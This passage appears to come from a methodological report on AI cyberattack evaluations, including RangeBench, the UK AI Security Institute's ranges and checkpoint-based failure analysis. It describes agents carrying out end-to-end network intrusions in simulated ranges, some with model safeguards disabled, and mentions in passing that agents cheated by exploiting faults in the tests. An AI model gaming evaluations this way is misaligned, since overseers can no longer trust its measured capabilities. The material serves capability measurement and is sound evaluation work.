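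That fall doesn't establish that the agent becomes more reliable as it goes along. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the same curve of success rate against task length can result from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within a task, because tasks differ in difficulty and agents fail the hard ones early. RangeBench improves on such curves by measuring the same attack at three depths, but one run per network isn't enough to separate growing reliability from differences in difficulty.

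Under Zhao's assumptions, including that repeated runs of a task are independent, how often runs on the same network agree supplies the missing information. If the network alone determined whether Kimi-K3 got past the first machine, two runs on the same network would always agree, and both would succeed on 74% of networks. If all networks were equally difficult, both would succeed on only 54% (arithmetic). The developers ran Kimi-K3 twice on each network while collecting a separate set of attack records, and kept 2,215 of the 2,296 runs. Those records could show how much of the variation comes from differences between networks, although random refusals would look like variation between runs.

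### What the agent knows about the network

In the main test, the agents knew which vulnerabilities to look for. A phase test often provides similar help, since the evaluator chooses one target and describes the task. RangeBench also measured complete attacks in which the agents had less information.

Kimi-K3 completed 15.4% of attacks when it received only the entry address and the objective. Adding a map of the network raised this to 20.1%, and also adding the target services, vulnerability names and necessary credentials raised it to 55.7%. The other models succeeded about four to five times as often with the most information as with the least. GLM-5.2 rose from 10.8% to 41.2%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 8.1% to 36.2%, and GPT-5.6-Luna from 4.5% to 23.5%.

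The separate collection of Kimi-K3 runs shows where the information helped. Its published categories are complete success, partial progress and no progress, so adding the first two gives the share of runs that got past the first machine. All figures are percentages, and every column except the third is calculated.

| Information provided | Passed the first machine | Completed the attack | Completed it, given entry | Entry rate cubed |
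|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry address and objective | 46.3 | 15.1 | 33 | 9.9 |
| Network map added | 52.5 | 19.9 | 38 | 14.5 |
| Services, vulnerabilities and credentials added | 73.7 | 55.7 | 76 | 40.0 |

The last package of information raised the entry rate by a factor of 1.4 and doubled the chance of finishing after entry. Agents evidently had more trouble identifying useful weaknesses inside the network than the main test suggests. Cubing the entry rate still underestimates end-to-end success in all three conditions, so this doesn't depend on naming the vulnerabilities.

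A prediction that mixes conditions can instead be too high. If an evaluator used scores from the best-informed condition to predict the success rate of an attack that starts with only an entry address, the estimate would be 55.7%, nearly four times the actual rate. The error would arise because the phase tests provided information that the agent had to find for itself in the complete attack, not because of an interaction effect or the scaffold.

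*AgentCyberRange* found a similar effect with almost the same three levels of information. For attacks inside a network, a map gave several agents little benefit, while specific hints, such as the names of vulnerabilities, raised the best agent's success rate from 31.7% to 46.3%. That is an increase by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3.6 for Kimi-K3 in RangeBench. The difference is partly due to scoring, because *AgentCyberRange* gives credit for separate objectives, while RangeBench's rate counts only complete three-machine attacks. If Kimi-K3's end-to-end rate came from three equally likely steps, the extra information would also raise success on each step by a factor of about 1.5, the cube root of 3.6.

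Naming a vulnerability also helped much older models. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known critical vulnerabilities with their descriptions and 7% without them. Descriptions may help partly by reminding the model of material from its training. RangeBench can't separate this effect from the value of knowing where to look, because it added the vulnerability names, services and credentials together.

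### What else is on the network

A phase test also usually limits the number of irrelevant machines. RangeBench varied this number by placing each chain in networks with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible nodes, without changing the vulnerabilities or the information the agent received. Kimi-K3's success rate fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, 53.9% and 50.2% as the networks grew. The other three models also lost about 10 percentage points between the smallest and largest networks.

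The two models lost a similar number of percentage points, but GPT-5.6-Luna lost a larger share of its successes. Its success rate fell from 29.0% to 19.2%, a drop of about a third, while Kimi-K3's fell by about a sixth (calculated from the success rates). A composite prediction based on tests in small networks would therefore overestimate both models' success on large ones, but by a larger factor for GPT-5.6-Luna, the weaker model.

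On larger networks, median tool calls rose by 51% to 74% and median running time by 71% to 84%. *AgentCyberRange* offers a likely explanation, since its agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. In RangeBench, some agents may also have run out of time. On the largest networks, median running times were 57 minutes for Kimi-K3, 60 for GLM-5.2 and 64 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, close to or above the one-hour limit (the measured times can include delays that don't count toward the limit). GPT-5.6-Luna's median was only 35 minutes, yet its success rate fell by a similar number of points, so the time limit probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

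The developers' error bounds for the effect of network size include zero, but they come from a very conservative method that makes almost no assumptions about the data. For Kimi-K3's 10.6-point decline, a conventional calculation gives a standard error of about 4 points (arithmetic), even without using the matching between chains, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance.

The exact values also need some caution because the reported figures are slightly inconsistent. Each size should have 287 runs per model, but 60.8% of 287 is 174.5, which is not a whole number of runs. The averages across the four sizes also differ from the overall success rates, by up to 0.6 points (for GPT-5.6-Luna). These discrepancies are small compared with the 10-point declines.

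Network size is a shared cause, because a large network can make all three machines harder to attack, but it explains almost none of the error from cubing the entry rate. If success on each machine varied only with network size, by enough to produce Kimi-K3's four end-to-end rates, its overall success would be about 0.1 points above the cube of its average per-machine rate (calculated here). The actual gap is 15.5 points.

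### Which attacks the benchmark includes

RangeBench contains only three-machine chains with one intended order. Real networks can offer several routes, so an agent that fails on one machine may find another way in. Multiplying the scores for a single route would leave out these alternatives and so underestimate the chance that the whole attack succeeds. RangeBench's networks also run in Linux containers and don't cover Windows domains or cloud access systems.

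The results also don't show that these models could attack well-protected targets. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the more capable models in Luna's family, could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks against hardened targets in its tests. Yet Luna completed 23.5% of RangeBench's attacks when the vulnerabilities were named. "End to end" describes how much of an attack an evaluation covers, so evaluators have to state the difficulty of the target separately.

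The benchmark results come from one run for each model, network and information level. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes how often evaluations rely on a single run. In *AgentCyberRange*, GPT-5.5 completed an average of 31.7% of its objectives inside networks per attempt, but 43.9% in at least one of three attempts. With hundreds of chains, RangeBench can still estimate average success reasonably well, but it can't show whether an agent that failed on a particular network would usually fail there. The order of similar models is also uncertain, because the developers put conservative bounds of 8 points on either side of each end-to-end rate.

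The selection of networks has a less obvious effect on the check against the cubed entry rate. RangeBench includes only networks on which the guided agent, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had completed the attack. This excludes combinations that don't work, but also some that a different agent could handle. Given the same guidance on 150 rejected networks, Kimi-K3 completed the attack on 12 (8%).

Selection of this kind could reverse the direction of the prediction error. If the developers had kept all 1,840 candidate networks and Kimi-K3 had completed none of the rejected ones, its end-to-end success would have been 55.7% of 62.4%, or about 35%. If its entry rate had stayed at 73.8%, the cubed prediction would still have been 40%, which is too high. But the entry rate would probably have fallen too, because some rejected networks may have faulty entrances, and the size of that fall would determine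 whether the prediction was above or below the result.

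## The UK AI Security Institute's ranges and its isolated tasks

RangeBench has hundreds of machine-built attack chains and one run on each. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, instead has a few ranges that experts built by hand, and it usually runs a model about ten times on each. It also gives many of the same models a large set of isolated tasks. Its reports therefore include both kinds of result, such as 73% on expert tasks and 3 completions in 10 attempts on a range. The task score can't serve as a forecast of the range result, mainly because the tasks aren't parts of the attack that the range simulates, though a reader could easily take it as one.

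### The isolated tasks

AISI's "narrow" suite has 96 capture-the-flag tasks in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves without its source code). For comparisons over time, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of them: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners with 3 to 10 years of experience, and 8 for experts with more than 10.

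The budget is in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI often allows only 2.5 million per attempt so that it can compare new models with old ones, but it has also allowed 50 million on the two harder levels. With the larger budget and five runs per task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. A year earlier, no model could complete any of them.

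Later that month AISI published expert-level scores for four models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists them as 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. All four scores match whole numbers of successes out of 105, which would fit 21 tasks with five runs each. If that count is right and repeated runs on a task mostly agree, each score has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the difference between 73% and 68.6% for Mythos Preview could easily be due to chance.

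The same suite also produced scores close to 100%. AISI estimates that six of the tasks would each take a human expert eight hours or more. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Evidently the tasks that take people longest aren't always the hardest for models.

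### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI began with public capture-the-flag exercises and later built its own ranges. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, writes that AISI made the change because the exercises were too simple and unrealistic and did little to represent defensive monitoring.

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent has to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the scaffold as standard, with the model alternating between reasoning and using security tools. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, so the scaffold condenses old material when the record gets too long.

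Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the equipment that runs physical machinery. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

In both ranges the agent starts with access to the network, so the "end-to-end" results don't cover the initial break-in. In the terms of the earlier sections, AISI supplies that phase as an ideal input. At the time of these tests, the ranges also had no defenders or defensive software, and agents were not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had been given access, but that the results didn't show how it would perform against well-defended ones.

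Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office-computing part of the range, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. In late April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported 3 of 10.

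### Raising 73% to the 32nd power

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three out of ten runs. If the expert score of 73% were the chance of success on each of the range's 32 steps, multiplying would predict a completion rate of 0.73³², or about 0.004%, which is one completion in roughly 24,000 runs.

The range results imply a very different success rate per step. If 30% of runs complete 32 steps, the average success rate per step is the 32nd root of 0.30, or 96.3%. For the newer version's 60%, it is 98.4%. These averages are geometric means of the conditional scores. Each is the single rate that would produce the observed completion rate if it applied to every step.

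| Success on each part | Completes 32 steps | Completes 9 milestones |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.004% | 6% |
| 90% | 3% | 39% |
| 95% | 19% | 63% |
| 96.3% | 30% | 71% |
| 98.4% | 60% | 87% |
| 99% | 72% | 91% |

All figures in the table are calculated. The top row alone shows a problem with the method. The Last Ones is the same attack whether AISI counts 32 steps or nine milestones, but the prediction changes by a factor of about 1,400. The number of parts in the attack is a natural exponent for an isolated score only if the isolated tasks are the same size as those parts.

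Most steps of The Last Ones must be much smaller jobs than an expert task. The range represents 20 hours of expert work over 32 steps, which works out to an average of about 38 minutes per step, and its token limit works out to about 3 million tokens per step. A single expert task could use 50 million tokens, half the limit for the whole range. An agent that fails a quarter of the expert tasks could therefore still get through nearly every step. The expert tasks also test particular skills, some of which the range may never require.

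The tasks that take people eight hours or more lead to the opposite error, a prediction that is too high. GPT-5.5 solved all six when it had enough tokens, and 100% to any power is still 100%. The same calculation with its score on expert tasks, 71.4%, gives 0.002%. The model's predicted success rate is therefore almost zero or 100%, depending on which tasks in the suite the evaluator picks, while its actual rate was 20% or 30%. The perfect score is also weak evidence about how the model would do on a single long task, because six tasks are a tiny sample and the longest takes an expert 12 hours, well short of 20. AISI notes that its tasks aren't long enough to show how quickly reliability would fall beyond that.

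### Small changes in a long chain

Even with the right isolated tests, small errors in the success rate of each step would compound over 32 steps. Near the values in the table, a 1% relative change in every step's success rate changes the total by about 32%. If isolated tests put each step at 97.3% and the true rate in a run were 96.3%, multiplying the rates over 32 steps would predict a completion rate of 42% instead of 30%. An isolated test could easily overstate a step's success rate by one point if it had a cleaner starting state or a clearer instruction than the full run.

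Evaluators would also struggle to measure such differences directly. They would need roughly 900 attempts with each version of the model to distinguish a 96.3% success rate from 98.4% on a single step, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (arithmetic). Pooling all 32 steps would reduce this to about 28 attempts per step, but only if the improvement were spread evenly across the steps.

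Working back from complete runs to the average step narrows the uncertainty. Three completions in ten attempts give a 95% interval of about 7% to 65% for the completion rate, but taking the 32nd root of both ends gives an average success rate per step of between about 92% and 99%. A few complete runs can therefore establish that an agent is fairly reliable on the average step, while step scores that look just as precise are a poor guide to how often it will finish.

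The agent's chance of success on any particular step may be far from the 96.3% average. If 31 steps always succeeded and one succeeded 30% of the time, the completion rate would also be 30%. The improvement from 30% to 60% could then come entirely from that one step, and describing it as a gain of two points per step would be misleading. The difference matters for extrapolation, because a general gain in reliability should carry over to other long attacks, but learning to get past one obstacle may not help elsewhere.

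An agent on the range can also retry a step until it runs out of tokens, so the 96.3% is the chance that it eventually completes the step, and that chance depends on the token limit. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that a higher limit would improve the results. No tested model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. A limit of 25 million would therefore have given every model a completion rate of zero.

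### Average steps and the chance of finishing

AISI's charts for The Last Ones show the average number of steps completed as token use rises. This is a sensible measure when few models finish, because it still distinguishes models by how far they get. But the average can be much higher than the completion rate, as it was when the average was 22 of 32 steps (69%) and only 30% of attempts finished.

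Two invented sets of ten runs show how loosely the two measures are connected.

| | Steps completed in each run | Average | Completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | All ten runs stop after 22 | 22 | 0% |
| Set B | Five runs complete all 32, five stop after 12 | 22 | 50% |

Set A would suggest a single obstacle after step 22 that the agent never gets past. In set B, the agent either gets stuck early or completes every step. A defender would worry far more about the agent in set B, but the average would not show the difference.

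The average sets an upper limit on the number of completed runs. Ten runs that average 22 steps total 220, and each completed run accounts for 32 steps, so at most six can have finished. The average gives no useful lower limit, because all the runs could have fallen short unless it is above 31. For Opus 4.6, an average of 16 would have been compatible with zero to five completions.

When AISI reports both the average number of steps and the number of completed runs, readers can calculate how far the failed runs got on average. Mythos Preview's ten runs totalled about 220 steps, of which the three completed runs account for 96. The other seven therefore stopped after about 18 steps on average. If every step had the same 96.3% chance of success, failed runs would stop after about 12 steps on average. The actual failures came later, which would fit with the harder steps being in the second half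 of the chain, but seven runs are too few to rule out chance.

Steps also differ too much in difficulty for the average to work as a scale. GLM-5.2, one of the models in RangeBench, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. A straight-line extrapolation from its early progress would have predicted a much better result.

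### Comparing the two Mythos versions

The rise from 3 completions in 10 runs to 6 in 10 could easily be due to chance. If both versions were equally likely to complete the range, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.37 (Fisher's exact test, calculated here). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each version.

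The newer version may still be better. It also completed Cooling Tower, which its predecessor had failed to do, and better results on two ranges are stronger evidence than better results on one. But a figure such as "twice as reliable" has almost no support. Comparisons between developers are just as poorly supported, since GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both have 3 completions in 10, and one lucky run would change either rate by ten percentage points.

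### What the isolated scores do predict

Although the isolated scores can't be multiplied together, they do tell us something about the ranges. By the end of April, the two models that had completed The Last Ones were also the two that scored around 70% on expert tasks. GPT-5.4, which scored 52%, hadn't completed the range in ten attempts. An evaluator could have used the isolated tasks to guess which models were likely to complete it.

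AISI found that two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did worse on The Last Ones range than closed models with similar scores on isolated tasks. Guessing their range results from their isolated scores would therefore have overestimated them. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on the isolated tasks at all four difficulty levels, but on the range it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, an older model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the isolated tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

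AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than isolated tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. Still, if two models have equal isolated scores but different range results, no formula that uses only the isolated scores can predict both range results correctly, whether or not it multiplies them.

### Zero Energy, a range without a planned route

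AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) introduced a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The agent has to gain administrative control of the research systems. The Last Ones was built with a planted chain of weaknesses, but Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberate way through.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest cybersecurity simulation in all 12 of its runs, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short one other run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

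The conditions differed from those of the earlier ranges. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the machines had automated protection software, which The Last Ones lacked, but there was no security team to respond to alerts. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards, and some Windows protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, 73 million tokens and $168. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, cautioned that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

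Zero Energy poses a more basic problem for composite predictions than The Last Ones does. It has no planned route, so evaluators have no fixed list of steps to test separately. They could reconstruct the steps from a successful run, but another run might take a different route.

The jump from 0% to 100% also has more than one possible explanation. The newer models could be more reliable in general. On a hypothetical range with 32 steps, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 99.5% would raise the completion rate from 3% to 85%. The newer models could also be getting past a single obstacle that stopped the older ones. And results from one network can exaggerate the difference between models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from another evaluator, Irregular, gives average success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra on a set of multi-step scenarios, which is a large improvement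 but much smaller than the change from 0% to 100%.

AISI intended the agents to begin outside the protected part of the network. A misconfiguration gave them more access to internal systems than planned, though still no login credentials. The 12 out of 12 result is therefore for attacks that started partly inside, and the chance of success from the intended starting point may be lower.

### What a real check would need

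To compare isolated scores with The Last Ones properly, AISI would have to publish success rates for each step and from several starting points.

AISI could compute the first set, a conditional score for every step, from the runs it already has. These scores would show where the seven failed runs of the first Mythos Preview stopped, and whether the newer version improved at one step or at many. Because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, the scores should also separate steps that an agent completed legitimately from those where it exploited a fault in the test.

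The second set would need new runs by the milestone method, with the agent starting from a prepared state at each of the nine milestones. These runs would have to use the same model version and scaffold as the complete runs. Multiplying the isolated scores would then give a true composite prediction for The Last Ones. The 73% score is not such a prediction because it comes from unrelated tasks.

This would cost little in model use. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Opus 4.6. Twenty attempts at each of the nine milestones, each with a ninth of the full budget, would use as many tokens as 20 complete runs and cost about $1,700. For a model that completes about 30% of runs, the prediction would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Another 45 complete runs, costing about $3,800, would measure the actual rate with a standard error of about 7 points.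 Comparing the two could detect a prediction error of about 30 points, but not one of 10. Apart from AISI's price, these figures are this report's own calculations. Newer models may cost more, and staff would have to prepare and check nine starting states.

Dividing the budget equally would create another problem, because complete runs share one budget among all the milestones, as in CyberGym-E2E. AISI would need to report success from each starting point at several token limits. A run that reaches the fifth milestone with 40 million tokens left should be compared with a run started at that milestone with 40 million tokens.

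With budgets matched in this way, The Last Ones would have one advantage as a test over CyberGym-E2E and RangeBench. Every agent faces the same network, so none can reach the later milestones because it drew an easier one. If agents that reached the fifth milestone themselves did better or worse from there than agents that AISI placed there, the difference would point to an interaction effect, or to a shared cause that varies from run to run, such as refusals. The result would apply only to this network.

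AISI's plans for Zero Energy are a step in this direction. The next version will have two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. To use invented figures, if agents starting outside got in 60% of the time and agents starting inside reached the objective 90% of the time, the composite prediction for the whole attack would be 54%. The complete runs from outside would then show whether agents that had broken in by themselves also reached the objective 90% of the time.

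## Did the agent fail the phase, or never reach it?

An agent can fail before it reaches the phase an evaluator wants to study, as Mythos Preview did on Cooling Tower. The run then counts as a failure but contains no information about that phase. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to distinguish failing a phase from never reaching it, and tried it on small simulated security tasks. When they repeated their main experiment with a newer model, the diagnosis no longer held.

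### The gating checkpoint

For each ability they test, Shao and colleagues choose a gating checkpoint, the earliest point at which the agent has the information it needs to use that ability. In a test of whether an agent can reuse a password it found, the gating checkpoint would be when the password first appears in the output the agent receives.

The evaluator then reports three numbers: the share of all runs that complete the task, the share that reach the gating checkpoint, and the share of those that go on to complete the task. If no run can succeed without passing the checkpoint, the numbers are related by

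overall success = checkpoint reach × success among runs that reach it.

This is the chain rule with two phases, and the last factor is a conditional phase score for everything after the checkpoint. Either factor can cause a low overall success rate, so an evaluator needs at least two of the three numbers to tell which factor is low.

An agent gets credit for a checkpoint only if the evidence appears in its record, for example in a service's response. Trying the right action isn't enough. Runs that fail before the checkpoint still count in the overall success rate.

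### Nine failures before the value appeared

In the main task, Controlled State Reuse, a program generates a new value for each instance. The agent has to find the value, complete 2, 8 or 20 required actions in the short, medium and long versions respectively, and then use the value to obtain the final result. Seeing the value is the third of ten checkpoints and is the gating checkpoint.

Shao and colleagues ran two of Google's older models five times on each version. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in only 5. From those rates alone, an evaluator would probably conclude that Flash has trouble remembering information during a long task, and a developer might try to improve its memory.

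But Flash encountered the value in only 6 of its 15 runs, and it succeeded in 5 of those. The other nine runs failed before Flash reached the value, so better memory could have prevented at most one of its ten failures.

Flash reused the value in 5 of the 6 runs where it obtained it, but six runs are too few to establish how reliably it does so. The exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 36% to almost 100% (arithmetic). The 15 runs show where most of the failures occur, but estimating the success rate of the later phase reliably would take many more runs that reach it.

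The overall success rates for the three versions could also mislead someone into thinking that a longer delay helps Flash remember. Flash saw the value in one of five short runs, one of five medium runs and four of five long runs. The length of the required sequence can't have caused this difference, because the sequence begins only after the agent has seen the value. But the difference carries over into overall success, which by arithmetic must have been at least 3 in 5 on the long version and at most 1 in 5 on each of the others.

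In an earlier task, Delayed Secret Reuse, Flash succeeded in four of five short runs but only two of five long ones. It found the secret in all five long runs, but the long version also required it to discover where to use the secret, which it did in only two. It reused the secret correctly in both, so the lower success rate does not show that Flash forgot the secret. Because finding the secret was not enough to make reuse possible, a memory test should place its gating checkpoint after the agent has everything else it needs.

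A high success rate can hide the same problem. Another task was meant to compare how agents behave when they retry an action with an unclear result, depending on whether the retry works or is unclear again. The two Gemini 2.5 models completed 18 of 20 runs, but they generally switched to another approach after the first unclear result and never got a second, so their runs provide no evidence for the comparison.

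### Testing the diagnosis with a hint

Checkpoints show where a run stopped, but not why. In the records of several failed runs, Flash kept trying a remote login service when it first needed to look at the web services. Shao and colleagues hypothesized that this caused the failures and designed an experiment to test it.

In their first attempt, they reminded the agent of the value it had seen earlier, but the reminder came too late in the task. Both runs got far enough to receive a message in only two of five matched pairs, and all four of those runs succeeded, again showing that most failures happened before that point.

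They then wrote a hint that identified which services used the web and which one was for remote login. It didn't reveal the value, its location, any login details or the later steps. After a trial on five instances, they fixed the design and generated 92 new instances of the medium version. Flash attempted each instance three times:

- with the hint, delivered after its second completed command;
- with a control message of the same length, delivered at the same point, that contained nothing useful about the task;
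- with no message.

Any interruption might change what an agent does next, so comparing the hint with the control message separates the effect of the hint's information from the effect of receiving a message. Using the same instances for both conditions prevents one from getting easier instances by luck.

Faults in the experiment's software cut short 7 of the 276 runs. Five of those had the control message, which left 87 complete pairs. Flash saw the value in 83 of the 87 runs with the hint (95.4%) and 57 of the 87 with the control message (65.5%). The overall success rate rose from 64.4% with the control message to 94.3% with the hint.

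McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the two runs had different results. In 29 pairs, only the run with the hint reached the checkpoint, and in 3 pairs, only the run with the control message did. If the hint had no effect, each of these 32 differences would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 390,000 experiments. The result would still be clear even if all five interrupted control runs had reached the checkpoint.

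The hint's measured benefit is smaller when the comparison is with runs that received no message. On the 90 instances with valid runs in both conditions, Flash saw the value in 95.6% of runs with the hint and 72.2% of runs without a message. That is a difference of 23 percentage points, compared with 30 when the baseline is the control message. The control message may have distracted Flash slightly, or the gap between the two estimates may be chance. The smaller figure is the better estimate of how much the hint would improve ordinary runs.

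Across all three conditions, Flash completed the task in 205 of the 210 runs in which it saw the value (97.6%). In the control runs, it succeeded 98.2% of the time after reaching the checkpoint. With the hint, it reached the checkpoint in 95.4% of runs. Multiplying these two rates predicts 93.7% overall success with the hint, close to the observed 94.3%. For this model, an evaluator could therefore have closely estimated overall success by correcting only the discovery rate.

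### The same hint with a newer model

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026. Doshi (2026) describes it in *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* as the company's most intelligent workhorse model yet for coding and agents. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with this model, using the same 92 instances, messages, scaffold and limits. They again fixed the analysis in advance. Ninety-one pairs were complete.

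| | 2.5 Flash, control message | 2.5 Flash, hint | 3.7 Flash, control message | 3.7 Flash, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the checkpoint | 65.5% | 95.4% | 98.9% | 79.1% |
| Completed the task | 64.4% | 94.3% | 44.0% | 30.8% |
| Completed it, given the checkpoint (arithmetic) | 98% | 99% | 44% | 39% |

The hint that had helped the older model made the newer one less likely to see the value. In 19 pairs, only the run with the control message reached the checkpoint, and in one pair, only the run with the hint did. If the hint had no effect, a split this uneven would occur about once in 25,000 experiments. Overall success also fell with the hint, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

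Shao and colleagues explain that most of Gemini 3.7 Flash's failures now came after it found the value. It rarely had trouble finding the value, so it didn't need the hint. Across all three conditions, it completed the task in only 90 of the 249 runs in which it saw the value (36.1%).

This explains why the hint couldn't help much, since only one run with the control message had missed the checkpoint, but not why the hint did harm. The control message didn't cause the difference, because runs with no message also reached the checkpoint more often than runs with the hint (roughly 87 of 90, calculated from the published totals). The hint may have distracted the model from a search it would otherwise have carried out, but the experiment didn't test this.

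By the same subtraction, the newer model completed about a quarter of its runs when it received no message and 44% when it received the control message. A message with no useful content may therefore have helped it after the checkpoint. Nobody planned this comparison, so a new experiment should test the result before anyone relies on it. If the effect is real, even the control condition gives a poor estimate of how the agent performs without a message.

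Gemini 3.7 Flash's later failures also don't show that it is bad at reusing information. After seeing the value, an agent still has to learn where to use it, complete eight required actions, use it correctly and obtain the result. The model could have failed at any of these steps, and Shao and colleagues say that their study doesn't establish the cause. To isolate reuse, the gating checkpoint would have to come after the eight actions. The existing records include checkpoints for these stages, so this analysis wouldn't need new runs.

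The scaffold's limits may also have affected the results. Each run stopped after 90 commands, 120 model turns or 12 consecutive formatting errors in the agent's requests, and each response was limited to 1,024 tokens. These limits barely affected the older model after it had seen the value, but a newer model that writes longer responses or uses a different format might reach them more often. Repeating some runs with looser limits would show whether they matter.

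### Carrying a correction to the next model

Suppose an evaluator had used the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict how often Gemini 3.7 Flash would succeed. The first experiment suggests that finding the value is the difficult part, and that an agent that finds it completes the task 97.6% of the time. The evaluator then measures how often the newer model finds the value, gets 98.9%, and multiplies the two rates to predict a success rate of 96.5%. The actual success rate with the control message was 44.0%.

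The prediction fails because one of its factors comes from another model, not because of the multiplication. A correction for the hint would fail too, since the hint raised checkpoint reach by 30 points for one model and lowered it by 20 for the other. Both models came from the same developer and ran on the same instances with the same scaffold.

This is one comparison between two models, so it doesn't establish how often corrections fail to transfer. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, found a similar reversal on school mathematics problems. Compared with a simple request to think step by step, a set of strict instructions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 93% to 97% but lowered GPT-5's from 96.4% to 94.0%. The parallel is weak because GPT-4o's gain came from only four problems out of 100, and the tasks involved no tools or long sequences of actions.

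A few runs can be enough to check whether an old correction still applies if the success rate has changed a lot. If Gemini 3.7 Flash had matched its predecessor's 97.6% success rate after the checkpoint, the chance of three or more failures in ten such runs would have been about 0.15%. At its actual rate of 36.1%, the chance is over 99% (both probabilities are calculated from the success rates). Ten runs past the checkpoint would therefore almost certainly have exposed the problem, although a smaller change would take many more runs to detect.

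### Which runs reach the checkpoint

As in RangeBench, agents may reach a checkpoint mostly on easier networks, which would make their success rate afterward look too good.

The hint experiment tests this directly for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 29 instances, only the run with the hint reached the checkpoint. At most one of those 29 runs failed afterward, because 82 of the 83 runs with the hint that reached the checkpoint in the complete pairs finished the task. Many more should have failed if those instances had been harder throughout. Selection had little effect here, probably because a program generated all the instances from the same template. Simulated networks with different software and defenses could vary much more.

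Selection also cannot explain Gemini 3.7 Flash's low success rate after the checkpoint. With the control message, it saw the value on almost every instance, so its score might include difficult instances that Gemini 2.5 Flash never got far enough to attempt. But Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 64% of all instances in that condition. If Gemini 3.7 Flash had completed the same instances and failed all the others, it would also have completed about 64%, rather than 44%.

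*Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) describes a more general way to separate reaching a state from finishing the task. Liu and Qian compared two versions of a language model, one trained on demonstrations and the other trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions. In a text-based simulation of household tasks, one version acted until it was exactly two actions from success. They then restored that state twice, with the same history and remaining budget, and let each version continue from its own copy.

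The version with reinforcement learning reached such states about six times as often and was also better at finishing from identical copies of them. Liu and Qian then asked whether its advantage at finishing was larger when it had also done the earlier part. It was larger when they counted every run, including those that never got close to success. When they counted only runs that reached the handoff, the estimated advantage was smaller, with a wide margin of error. The second calculation ignores how often each version reaches the handoff, and it compares the two versions on different sets of states.

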